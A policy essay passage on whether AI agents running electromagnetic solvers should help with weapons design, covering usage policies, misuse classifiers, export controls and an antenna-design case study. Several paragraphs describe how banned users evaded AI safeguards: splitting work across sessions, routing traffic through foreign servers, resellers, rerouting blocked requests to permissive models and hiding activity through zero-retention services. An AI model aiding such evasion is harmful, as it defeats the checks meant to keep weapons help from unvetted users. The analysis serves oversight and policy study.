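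The simulation software's vendor usually knows who holds a licence, but it may not see the design. The AI company therefore often knows more about the work in progress than any other outside firm, if the user describes the purpose honestly or reveals it by accident.

### What the written rules prohibit

Anthropic rewrote its weapons rules in 2026, with the new version taking effect on 12 November. It draws on misuse the company observed over the previous year, including in weapons development, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The older clause, archived online in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, prohibited producing, modifying or designing weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also prohibits testing weapons and developing "software or components for the testing or operation of weapons",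 and names targeting and fire control.

Some electromagnetic designs clearly fall under this wording. A railgun delivers "lethal or destructive force", and so does a microwave weapon that burns out electronics. A radar that aims a missile launcher is part of fire control. A long-range surveillance radar or a communications jammer is harder to classify, because the weapons section doesn't mention electronic warfare. Anthropic nevertheless banned the accounts behind the electronic warfare software described in its September report. An engineer would have trouble telling from the text whether designing a jamming antenna was allowed.

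OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and broader. They prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons).

Google's rules are more general. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids dangerous or illegal activities, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list "guides for building weapons" among the things the chatbot should not produce. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* allows exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. University antenna research, some of which has military sponsors, might qualify.

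xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI. The weapons item in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* covers "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". Neighbouring items prohibit critically harming human life and destroying property. A missile designer would probably break those rules, but someone designing a radar or a jammer could argue that none of them applied.

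Companies that release open-weight models set their rules in a licence. Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 prohibited military applications and weapon development, although Meta had announced in late 2024 that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The Chinese company DeepSeek prohibited military use in an early model licence, but in January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict how the model is used.

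### Exceptions for governments

OpenAI requires review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. It can also grant exceptions to other rules case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception covers only the approved partner and purpose. OpenAI could approve weapons design under this procedure, though its current policy does not state whether it would.

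Anthropic may also adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Its December 2025 explanation, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the company might permit and listed the criteria for exceptions, including the agency's legal powers and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. The ban on "the design or use of weapons" still applied to those customers. The November 2026 policy keeps the power to make exceptions but does not repeat that limit, so a government's engineers would have to learn from their contract what they may design.

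An AI company that refuses weapons design help to unvetted users but approves a defence ministry gives most of what they want to both supporters of defence use and those who want to limit access, while refusing everyone does not.

### Conventional weapons in the safety frameworks

Besides usage policies, which apply to customers, large developers have safety frameworks that commit them to test their models for certain dangerous abilities and to strengthen safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI covered some mix of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, and most also covered AI that speeds up AI research, but none had a category for conventional weapons.

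The difference exists because companies wrote the frameworks for catastrophes, and a single radar or drone cannot kill as many people as an engineered virus could. But a developer could follow its framework fully without ever checking whether a new model was good at designing conventional weapons. Anthropic added its weapons classifiers only after it had found people misusing Claude. Its drone tests are a step towards earlier warning, though they cover guidance software and not antennas, motors or magnets.

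### How companies enforce their rules

A usage policy gives the company grounds to close an account and shows honest users what to avoid, though it can't detect violations by itself. Anthropic's policy holds users responsible for what their agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems", so the rules apply to a solver on a private workstation even if the company can't see it. Developers used to disclose little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 study published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification for enforcement.

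Regional limits are a crude form of vetting because they screen users by location instead of purpose. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, for example. A company can check network addresses and other account details, but a user can appear to be in a permitted country by routing traffic through a rented server there, and the solver can run anywhere. Several of the people in Anthropic's September report got around the limits this way, and others bought access from unofficial resellers who served many customers through one account. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, and OpenAI now requires approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but neither rule helps much until the company discovers the reseller.

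A misuse classifier is usually a second AI model, trained on examples of permitted and prohibited requests, that scores each exchange for its resemblance to the prohibited ones. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer or flags it for review. A lower threshold catches more weapons work but also interrupts more civilian engineers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced new classifiers that detect and block requests related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. It expects them to be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual-use, but argues that introducing and improving them is better than leaving the risk unaddressed.

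A classifier is the fastest of these tools because it can act between solver runs. The purpose is clear when an engineer asks the agent for an antenna that will disable drones, but a request for only a certain gain at a certain frequency gives the classifier little evidence of purpose, and the solver's numerical results are unlikely to help.

Anthropic's experience in biology suggests that blocking can still reduce the help people get. Its filters kept a researcher planning work on a dangerous flu virus from using the stronger Claude models, leaving only the weakest, and the company judged the resulting uplift to be limited. In another case, an unofficial platform rerouted blocked requests to a competitor's more permissive model. A classifier therefore helps most when the alternatives are clearly worse than the model it protects.

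Account investigators can connect activity that a classifier processes separately. In Anthropic's weapons cases, users split their work across many sessions so that none revealed the whole programme. Investigators can read those sessions together, compare account details and look for linked accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company detects violations and can revoke access. Investigators reviewing a series of solver requests might find that a patch antenna, a power supply and a mounting bracket all belong to one weapon.

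Investigation is slower, however, and requires records. Some business customers have zero data retention, so the AI company does not keep the content of their requests. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Investigators also see only the part of a project that passes through the model. Anthropic admits that its view of the Yemeni missile programme was limited, although it found enough to identify the programme's aims.

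A ban stops further help, but the user keeps what they already have. Simulation scripts and finished designs still work after the account closes, and the group in Yemen had already built simulation software that does not need Claude. Banned users can also return. The operator of the biology platform was back within days, and within weeks was using accounts under new identities. Anthropic shares some findings with authorities and other AI companies, which makes it harder for banned users to switch providers.

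Under vetted access, a company checks people before they start, then relaxes particular safeguards for them. Anthropic names two such programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but its policy mentions none for radar, antenna or defence engineering. If the new classifiers block a legitimate engineer in those fields, the engineer has no equivalent programme to apply to. OpenAI's case-by-case approvals could fill this role for institutions, but a small antenna company may find it harder to negotiate an agreement than a large defence contractor would.

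Vetting works better than the other methods when the solver runs on a private machine, but it relies on the institution to supervise its own staff. If an approved engineer passes a design to someone else, the AI company will probably never know.

### Who should decide for the armed forces

An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, while an AI company answers mainly to its owners. On this view, a company should not decide what an army may do with a lawful product. The objection is also practical, because armed forces need to know that a tool will not refuse an order or change its behaviour during an operation. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept uncovered the request through a freedom of information lawsuit.

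The issue had already reached the courts in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept restrictions. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February 2026, a label that can restrict its use in federal contracts.

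The government made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

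The dispute was about how the armed forces would use Claude, not whether Claude could help engineers design equipment. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed modelling and simulation among the work Claude was already doing for the Pentagon.

In reply to the objection, Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and not to private companies. But he argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. His reliability argument is easier to defend, since a supplier often knows its product's faults better than the buyer does. His surveillance argument is a political judgement, and a government can fairly respond that legislatures and courts should make such judgements. Anthropic would have to answer that the law has not caught up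 with what AI makes possible.

OpenAI has taken a position close to Anthropic's without losing its military business. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company wrote bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its Pentagon work. OpenAI also promised, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to help public oversight bodies acquire the expertise and tools to supervise how governments use AI. This partly answers the democratic objection, although the bodies would rely on a supplier for help supervising the use of its product.

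None of this gives an anonymous customer a right to weapons design help. A defence ministry can identify itself, negotiate terms and turn to another supplier if it dislikes them, and a company that refuses to serve strangers takes no decision away from the ministry. The objection is much stronger against a company that refuses to help a democratic government's own engineers with a radar or a defence against drones. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to that refusal too, because a developer that can stop its model from designing a weapon also has influence over the model.

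## The case for legal controls on the software and on the weapons it helps design

An AI company's rules apply only to its own customers, and the company can rewrite them at any time. Supporters of legal control want laws that apply to every supplier and that courts can enforce with fines and prison sentences. A commercial solver is convenient to regulate because it has a vendor, a licence and an export classification. An investigator can find out who sold and who bought a copy.

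Most of the existing law is export control, which limits what foreigners can obtain but does not restrict a country's own weapons designers. Restricting those designers would require other law, such as the treaty duty to review new weapons, and governments have been much less willing to accept limits of that kind.

### How a program comes under a control list

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has the international rule closest to electromagnetic simulation. This informal group of 35 states tries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its members agree on a common control list by consensus and then write the controls into their national laws (Héau and Brockmann, *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, 2024). The group's decisions bind them politically but not legally.

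The 14 March 2024 edition of the list, MTCR (2024), has a chapter on stealth. Item 17.D.1 covers software "specially designed for reduced observables such as radar reflectivity" with applications in long-range missiles and drones. A note extends the item to software specially designed to analyse how well a design reduces its signature.

Many general solvers can calculate how strongly an object reflects radar, but that alone does not bring them under the item. Under the regime's narrow definition, a product "specially designed" for a missile can have no other function or use. A solver that car makers also use for parking sensors falls outside the definition, however well it predicts a missile's radar signature. Item 16.D.1, which covers software specially designed to simulate whole missiles, has the same limit, and its technical note emphasises airflow and heat.

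The list also covers "technology", meaning technical data and technical assistance. Item 17.E.1 includes databases specially designed for analysing signature reduction. If a laboratory ran an uncontrolled solver thousands of times on stealthy missile shapes to train a surrogate model, the results could fit that description, and the surrogate might count as controlled software. Item 11.E.1 covers knowledge of how to shield a missile's electronics from electromagnetic pulses and interference. In both cases, a licence is needed for what the general-purpose tool produces, even though the tool is uncontrolled.

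The American counterpart is entry 1D103 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items. Base's *ECCN 1D103*, an online copy of the entry, has nearly the same wording as the MTCR item but applies only to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The MTCR item also covers systems that fly as far with a lighter load, so the US entry is narrower on its own. It refers exporters to the US Munitions List, whose Category XIII describes similar military software and may cover some of what the entry leaves out. The European Union's dual-use list has an entry with the same number. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the EU updated its list to match the March 2024 MTCR edition.

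Software for radars, jammers and other conventional weapons comes under military lists instead. Many of these lists follow the Munitions List of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the list covers software in entry ML21 and technology in ML22. The Council of the European Union's *Common Military List of the European Union* (2025), approved on 24 February 2025, uses the same numbering. ML21 includes software specially designed for military use and for modelling or evaluating weapon systems, so it would cover a program written purely to design jammers but not an ordinary antenna solver.

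SIPRI notes that some states interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others, which can leave exporters unsure whether they need a licence. Software on open retail sale or in the public domain is generally exempt, so free solvers such as Meep fall almost entirely outside the control lists.

### Rules about the user

Even ordinary commercial solvers have export classifications. Ansys classifies HFSS, its full-wave solver, as 3D991 and most of its other products as EAR99, the class for items that are subject to the US Export Administration Regulations but not on the control list. Restrictions on both classes are light, so a phone company in most countries can buy software in either one without an export licence.

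The stricter rules depend on who the customer is. CSET separates controls on listed items from controls on end users, such as the US Entity List, which names organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. For many of these organisations, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the regulations, including EAR99 products. Another US rule, as it stood in 2025, required a licence to send certain lightly controlled items, including those in class 3D991, to China if the exporter knew they were for military use or a military user.

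| Program | Usual US classification | Who needs a licence to receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Software specially designed to reduce a long-range missile's radar signature | 1D103 | Almost every foreign user |
| HFSS | 3D991 | Users in embargoed countries, most organisations on the Entity List, military users in China |
| Most other Ansys products | EAR99 | Users in embargoed countries, most organisations on the Entity List |
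| Software that counts as a defence article | US Munitions List | Almost every foreign user |

States can also use catch-all rules to control items that are not on the control lists. Since 2003 the MTCR's guidelines have let a state require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. According to SIPRI, similar rules apply to military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. Outside those cases, a solver exported for conventional weapons work may not need a licence, depending on the exporting country.

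Governments can also list a single capability within a product family. Siemens classifies its chip design program Calibre as 3D991, but an edition for an advanced type of transistor falls under the stricter 3D006. A government could try the same with the radar-signature module of a general solver. It would have to word the listing to exclude car radar and air traffic control, which rely on the same calculation.

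Export rules based on who the user is suit solvers fairly well, since the input files don't show a design's purpose. But these rules depend on the exporter asking questions and the customer answering truthfully.

### Codes reserved for approved users

Governments can control the programs they own much more tightly. The US Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) develops engineering programs for designing ships, aircraft, vehicles and antennas. According to HPCMP's *Computational Research and Engineering Acquisition Tools and Environments (CREATE)*, only the US government and partner companies may use these programs, and all of them are export controlled. People must also register before using the department's supercomputers.

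According to HPCMP, the electromagnetic part of the family includes a full-wave solver called SENTRi and a ray-tracing program called Aurora. SENTRi combines finite elements inside an object with a method for the currents on its boundary. When an object is too large for SENTRi alone, engineers can run the two programs together, using SENTRi to model the antenna and Aurora to model the vehicle around it.

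Another example is Xpatch, a ray-tracing program that predicts radar signatures. *High Performance Software*, a page from AFRL DSRC, an Air Force research laboratory's computing centre, states that access is restricted and directs prospective users to a help desk.

The general methods are in textbooks, so restricting a government code mainly protects its refinements, its checks against measurements on real equipment, and its staff's knowledge of where the program fails. Those are worth protecting, but a foreign engineer who cannot get SENTRi can still buy a commercial solver that works on similar principles.

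Restricted codes are also the closest thing in current law to vetted access for an agent. The newer version of SENTRi has a Python scripting interface, so an approved engineer could in principle let an agent operate it. The agent's model would then receive restricted output from each simulation. If the model ran on a commercial provider's ordinary servers, the engineer might be exporting technical data to anyone who could open the provider's records. A defence laboratory can avoid this problem by running the model inside the same approved network as the solver.

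### How enforcement has gone

The US government has used end-user rules against engineering software several times, with mixed results. On 5 June 2020 it added the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University, two Chinese institutions with strong military links, to the Entity List. Students and staff soon lost access to MATLAB, a widely used engineering program for calculation and simulation made by the American company MathWorks. The company told them that US export rules required it to withdraw the licences.

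MathWorks cut off the universities' access quickly because it managed their licences itself. The cutoff was indiscriminate, since a student modelling a washing machine lost access along with anyone working on missiles. It also gave Chinese developers a reason to write substitutes.

In 2025 the government tried a broader control. Starting on 23 May, the Commerce Department sent letters to the three main suppliers of chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Cadence told investors that it now needed a licence to supply class 3D991 software and related technology to anyone in China. The department withdrew the requirement on 2 July, after the US and Chinese governments reached an understanding on trade.

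The letters concerned chip design, but HFSS has the same 3D991 classification, and Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys later that July. A similar letter could cut off China's civilian antenna engineers from a leading full-wave solver within a day. The case for such letters is also weaker because the US government dropped the 2025 rule in a trade negotiation after less than six weeks, and vendors and allies will find it harder to believe that the control was essential to security.

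On 28 July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Cadence would plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls through earlier sales and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Between 2015 and 2021 its Chinese subsidiary had sold about $45 million of chip design tools to the National University of Defence Technology, a military university that had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers with suspected nuclear weapons uses. Employees dealt with the university under the name Central South CAD Center, and one told colleagues to avoid its real name in English because the subject was too sensitive.

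Smaller cases follow the same pattern. Héau and Brockmann describe how Jonathan Soong, who worked for an American space research association, sold controlled flight-test software to Beihang University in Beijing through an intermediary. Beihang was on the Entity List for its ties to missile and drone programmes. Soong's job included checking that customers were allowed to receive the software. In April 2023 a court sentenced him to 20 months in prison and ordered him to pay $168,885.

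Soong arranged for the university to get the passcodes in July 2018, and prosecutors charged him in September 2022. In the Cadence case, about four years passed between the last sales and the plea. Prosecution may deter other exporters, but it cannot undo what a university has designed in the meantime. Both cases also began with an insider who knew the rules, so rewording a control list would not have prevented them.

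A settlement with 3D Systems, an American 3D printing company, is more relevant to AI agents. US authorities alleged more than 150 violations, including transfers of aerospace and military design files to China. According to Héau and Brockmann, many such breaches can arise from routine operations like preparing customers' quotes or backing up an email server. An agent that copies files between a solver, a supplier's website and an online model could make the same kind of unintended export much faster, unless the company marks its controlled files and blocks the agent's access to them.

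### Whether an agent's output can be controlled

The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict technical data about defence articles. They define this data by its use in designing, developing, producing or operating such articles, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that an AI model's answers can therefore be controlled. The Law Reform Institute, whose members wrote the article, tested publicly available models from four American developers with help from an ITAR specialist. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of defence article.

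The testers asked plain questions and used no tricks. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get round the rules. The result supports the legal point that a chatbot can produce controlled data, but it does not show whether someone could build a working radar from that data.

Both sets of US rules exempt published information, but a new design has not been published. Anyone may share a textbook formula for the size of a patch antenna, but the final dimensions of an antenna for a missile's radar, reached after forty simulations, would not be in any textbook. Agents that run solvers are therefore more likely to produce controlled data than chatbots that only summarise existing text.

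SIPRI notes, however, that the Wassenaar rules control technology attached to a listed item only if it is "required" for the performance that put the item on the list. General advice on meshing a model or reading a reflection plot would not meet that test, even if the user later applied it to a weapon.

Control lists also cover help that one person gives another. The MTCR's definition of technical assistance includes instruction, working knowledge and consulting services, and US arms rules require approval before an American helps a foreign person design a defence article. An AI agent that interprets simulation results and recommends the next design change does much of what a consultant does.

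In 2015 Norway expelled Hamid Reza Karimi, a professor at the University of Agder, over research with a Chinese doctoral student on controlling hypersonic aircraft. A lower court regarded the work as basic research and overturned the expulsion, but an appeal court disagreed. According to Héau and Brockmann, it held that the collaboration, not the published articles, had transferred the knowledge. By analogy, forty rounds of advice from an AI agent could be a controlled transfer even if each separate fact was public. No court in these sources has applied that reasoning to software, and a judge might well decide that only a person can give assistance.

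### Who the exporter is

US dual-use rules define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". Just Security argues that, for a model used online, the exporter is the company that developed and deployed it. The company chooses whether to screen users and filter answers, while the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

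This fits a chatbot better than an agent with a solver. In Mair and Baumgarten's trial, a numerical optimiser on the user's side calculated the antenna's final dimensions. If a foreign engineer did the same for a military antenna, the AI company would send little more than a function call, and a computer abroad would calculate the controlled dimensions. The company could still have provided assistance, but it would be hard to show that it had exported the design.

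Several parties might share responsibility in such a session. The solver's vendor licensed the program to the engineer, someone else may have written the MCP server that connects the solver to the AI system, and a reseller may have supplied the AI account. Export law can handle similar chains for physical goods because each shipment comes with documents, but tool calls have no equivalent paperwork.

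The AI company also has no reliable way to tell whether the information it sends is controlled. Classifying one document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location. Just Security argues that companies can't classify answers in real time, that blanket restrictions would severely limit useful engineering help, and that offering the model without controls risks breaking the law. It recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models can already do the same work.

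Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Universities and defence firms already use technology control plans to comply, combining staff screening, access limits, training and logs. An engineering firm could extend its plan to cover an AI agent by giving the agent no more access than the engineer who uses it.

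### Remote use and the June 2026 controls

When a foreign engineer runs a solver on an American cloud server and receives only the results, the Commerce Department has long held that the software has not been exported, because the engineer never gets the code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry has relied. The results may still be controlled technical data, however. Héau and Brockmann note that giving someone in another country access to controlled data through the cloud can count as a transfer, even between two branches of one company.

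On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from its position on remote use by ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

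The government issued the order over cybersecurity concerns, after an American company warned officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, identifies the company as Amazon and quotes a White House official who called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

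The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. This avoids the delay of public rule-making, according to Lawfare. The department based the letter partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown called this unprecedented.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, ending 18 days of restrictions. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it did so after reviewing the security problems. Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua,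 2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who prompts the model never sees its parameters, architecture or source code, so the company has released nothing covered by the deemed export rule, which governs releases to foreigners inside the country. The government might reply that a rival can extract some of the model's ability by training its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary compiled programs, which the rule excludes even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct their source code.

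A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Passing it would be better than sending another letter, because a published rule could specify which models, users and uses it covered.

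If remote access counted as an export, the controls would affect cloud-based solvers as well as AI models, at least where the software itself needed a licence for that user. Using an AI agent would make compliance much more work. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that controls on a model could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send it data automatically. An international engineering firm might have to know the nationality of every employee whose simulation request passed through the model.

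An online account or a managed licence can serve as a chokepoint for export controls. In the MATLAB and Anthropic cases, the companies cut off users without touching any hardware. These cases weaken the think tank R Street's claim that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with numbered goods that inspectors can track. R Street is right that software is hard to track once someone has a working copy, and both shutdowns also affected many people who posed no danger.

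The lists are also politically hard to update, because the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus and Russia belongs to both. New wording on AI agents or surrogate models would need Russian agreement and would still not bind China, which belongs to neither. The United States and its allies can adopt matching national rules without waiting for consensus, but exporters elsewhere could ignore them.

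### Legal review of new weapons

Export controls do not restrain the state that imposes them. The main international duty that applies to a state's own designs is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its armed forces review new weapons under their own policy.

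The Article 36 duty begins at the study stage, when engineers are still running simulations. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether its users could direct it at a military target. For a microwave weapon, they might need to know how far the beam spreads and whether it could disable equipment in a nearby hospital. Simulation can help answer both questions before anyone builds a prototype, so Article 36 supports giving reviewers the results and is no reason to keep simulation away from weapons designers.

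Agents could make the review harder by producing many more variants. A change that alters a weapon's effects needs a new assessment, and a small legal staff may not keep up with a design team exploring hundreds of concepts. A state could require lawyers to approve the few designs that reach the prototype stage, and engineers to keep the agent's simulation records for the lawyers.

The larger weakness is that each state judges its own weapons. Article 36 creates no international inspector and no duty to publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. The article also covers weapons, not the solvers or AI agents that help design them. A lawful radar could pass review however quickly an agent had designed it, even if that speed alarmed a neighbouring state.

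### Military exemptions in AI law

New AI laws mostly leave this gap open. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Its preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year also excludes national defence.

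The EU exemption doesn't cover systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, so a developer can't escape the act's duties by finding one defence customer. But it would cover a version built only for weapons engineers, which is the version that supporters of legal control most want to regulate.

The exemption rests on reasonable concerns, but they justify separate rules for defence better than they justify having none. Disclosure duties written for consumer products could expose military secrets, and a civilian regulator may know little about radar. A parliament could, for example, require its defence ministry to log AI agents' work on weapons, keep a named engineer responsible for each design and report to a committee with security clearance. These measures wouldn't need to reveal a design to a foreign government, and they would slow work much less than a ban would.

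### Faster design and stability between powers

Some people worry more about the pace of weapons development than about any single weapon. Armed forces plan by assuming that rivals' technology will improve at a roughly predictable rate. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), illustrates the danger of faster progress with the example of submarines that carry nuclear missiles. These submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all and so cannot prevent retaliation.

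In the paper's scenario, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The last of the planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment, but detection technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. A government that feared losing its submarines might build more weapons or put its other nuclear forces on higher alert. In a crisis, it might feel pressure to strike first.

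The tenfold rate is an assumption chosen to make the danger clear. Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting when it might happen, and they list the speed-up of militarily important science among the main uncertainties. Such research also needs sensors, ships and long trials at sea, so faster simulation would speed up only part of it. Magnetic simulation could also help the other side make its hulls harder to detect. The net advantage would depend on the physics and on how quickly each navy could refit its ships.

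Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary and one of the experts interviewed, expected AI's effect on armed forces to depend mainly on how well they absorb it. That would slow the upheaval but could also make it uneven. A country that reorganised its laboratories and factories quickly could pull ahead of a rival with equally good AI, and the rival might learn this only when new equipment appeared.

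The stability argument supports agreements between governments more than controls on vendors, because the countries that cause the most concern can develop their own solvers and models. Governments could agree not to use AI-designed systems against certain targets, such as each other's nuclear command networks, or to give notice before testing particular weapons. Limits on design work would be much harder to verify. Under Cold War treaties, each side could count the other's missile launchers by satellite, but satellites cannot detect a simulation, so inspectors would have to enter a rival's most secret laboratories to look for one.

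## Whether AI agents can run electromagnetic solvers well enough to design hardware

People who argue for opening, refusing or regulating access all assume that an AI agent with a solver can do useful design work. Experiments published in 2026 show that it can, at least for civilian devices and in simulation. Agents turned written requirements into detailed designs for antennas, a radio chip and an electric motor within hours or days. But the published results include no measurements of a finished device and no comparison between people working with an agent and similar people working without one.

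### A satellite navigation antenna in two hours

In the most complete example, Heinrichs and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum and TH Köln asked Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 to design an antenna for satellite navigation signals and an amplifier on one circuit board no larger than 120 × 120 mm. The board had to draw its power through the antenna cable and use only parts that two named distributors sold. The agent used CST for the antenna, ADS for the amplifier circuit and KiCad for the board layout. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that the job was finished when the design met every requirement in simulation, passed KiCad's automatic rule checks and included all the files a manufacturer needs.

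The prompt did not specify a board material. The agent first simulated the antenna on FR4, the ordinary circuit-board material, whereas an experienced radio engineer would routinely choose a low-loss one. On FR4, the antenna would radiate only 28% of the power it accepted, too little for the required gain. The same efficiency applies when the antenna receives. The agent then tried Rogers RO4350B, a material made for high frequencies, and chose it because the efficiency rose to 78%.

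Navigation satellites send circularly polarised waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. The axial ratio measures how closely an antenna matches this rotation. A perfect match is 0 dB, and the specification allowed up to 3 dB. The agent's design seemed stuck at that limit. The agent built a second model with a different feed, which ruled out the feed line as the cause. The problem was its search method, which changed one dimension at a time and sampled the frequencies too coarsely. When the agent varied the length of the patch and the size of its cut corners together, at the exact centre frequency, the axial ratio fell to 2.46 dB.

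| Quantity | Required | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna gain, straight ahead | at least 3 dBic | 5.15 dBic |
| Axial ratio | at most 3 dB | 2.46 dB |
| Amplifier gain | at least 25 dB | 36.9 dB |
| Noise figure (noise the amplifier adds) | below 1 dB | 0.77 dB |
| Reflection at the amplifier's output | at most −10 dB | −16.8 dB |
| Stability factor (above 1, the amplifier will not oscillate) | above 1 | at least 1.96 |

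The unit dBic means that the ideal antenna used for comparison is circularly polarised.

Midway through the project, the engineer asked for a filter against interference from phones and Wi-Fi. The agent picked one that lost slightly more of the wanted signal than the alternative but blocked the unwanted bands better. With the filter, the whole chain had a noise figure of 1.69 dB, but the design still passed because the 1 dB limit applied only to the amplifier. The choice was probably sensible, but it shows how much the outcome depends on what the engineer specifies.

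The agent also noticed that its first amplifier circuit exceeded the voltage limit in the transistor's data sheet, and it redesigned the circuit without a reminder.

The engineer never operated any of the three programs but had to correct the design. The agent had simulated one junction in the amplifier as a crossing of two lines, but the board had a T-shaped junction there. The engineer also asked it to square off rounded line ends to match the simulation, cut the corner off a sharp bend in the feed line and enlarge an opening in the board's protective coating. An automatic check had already confirmed that the board connected the same parts as the simulated circuit, but it had not caught these faults, which the engineer found by looking at the layout.

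The work took about two hours. At three to five minutes per run, that is enough for at most 40 fine-mesh antenna simulations in sequence, so it helped that a patch with cut corners is the standard shape for this purpose. Heinrichs and colleagues point out that specialists in antennas, circuits, layout and purchasing would normally share such a job, but they don't say how long a human team would take. They also warn that the method needs an engineer who can judge whether intermediate results are plausible. The prototype had not yet been fabricated or measured.

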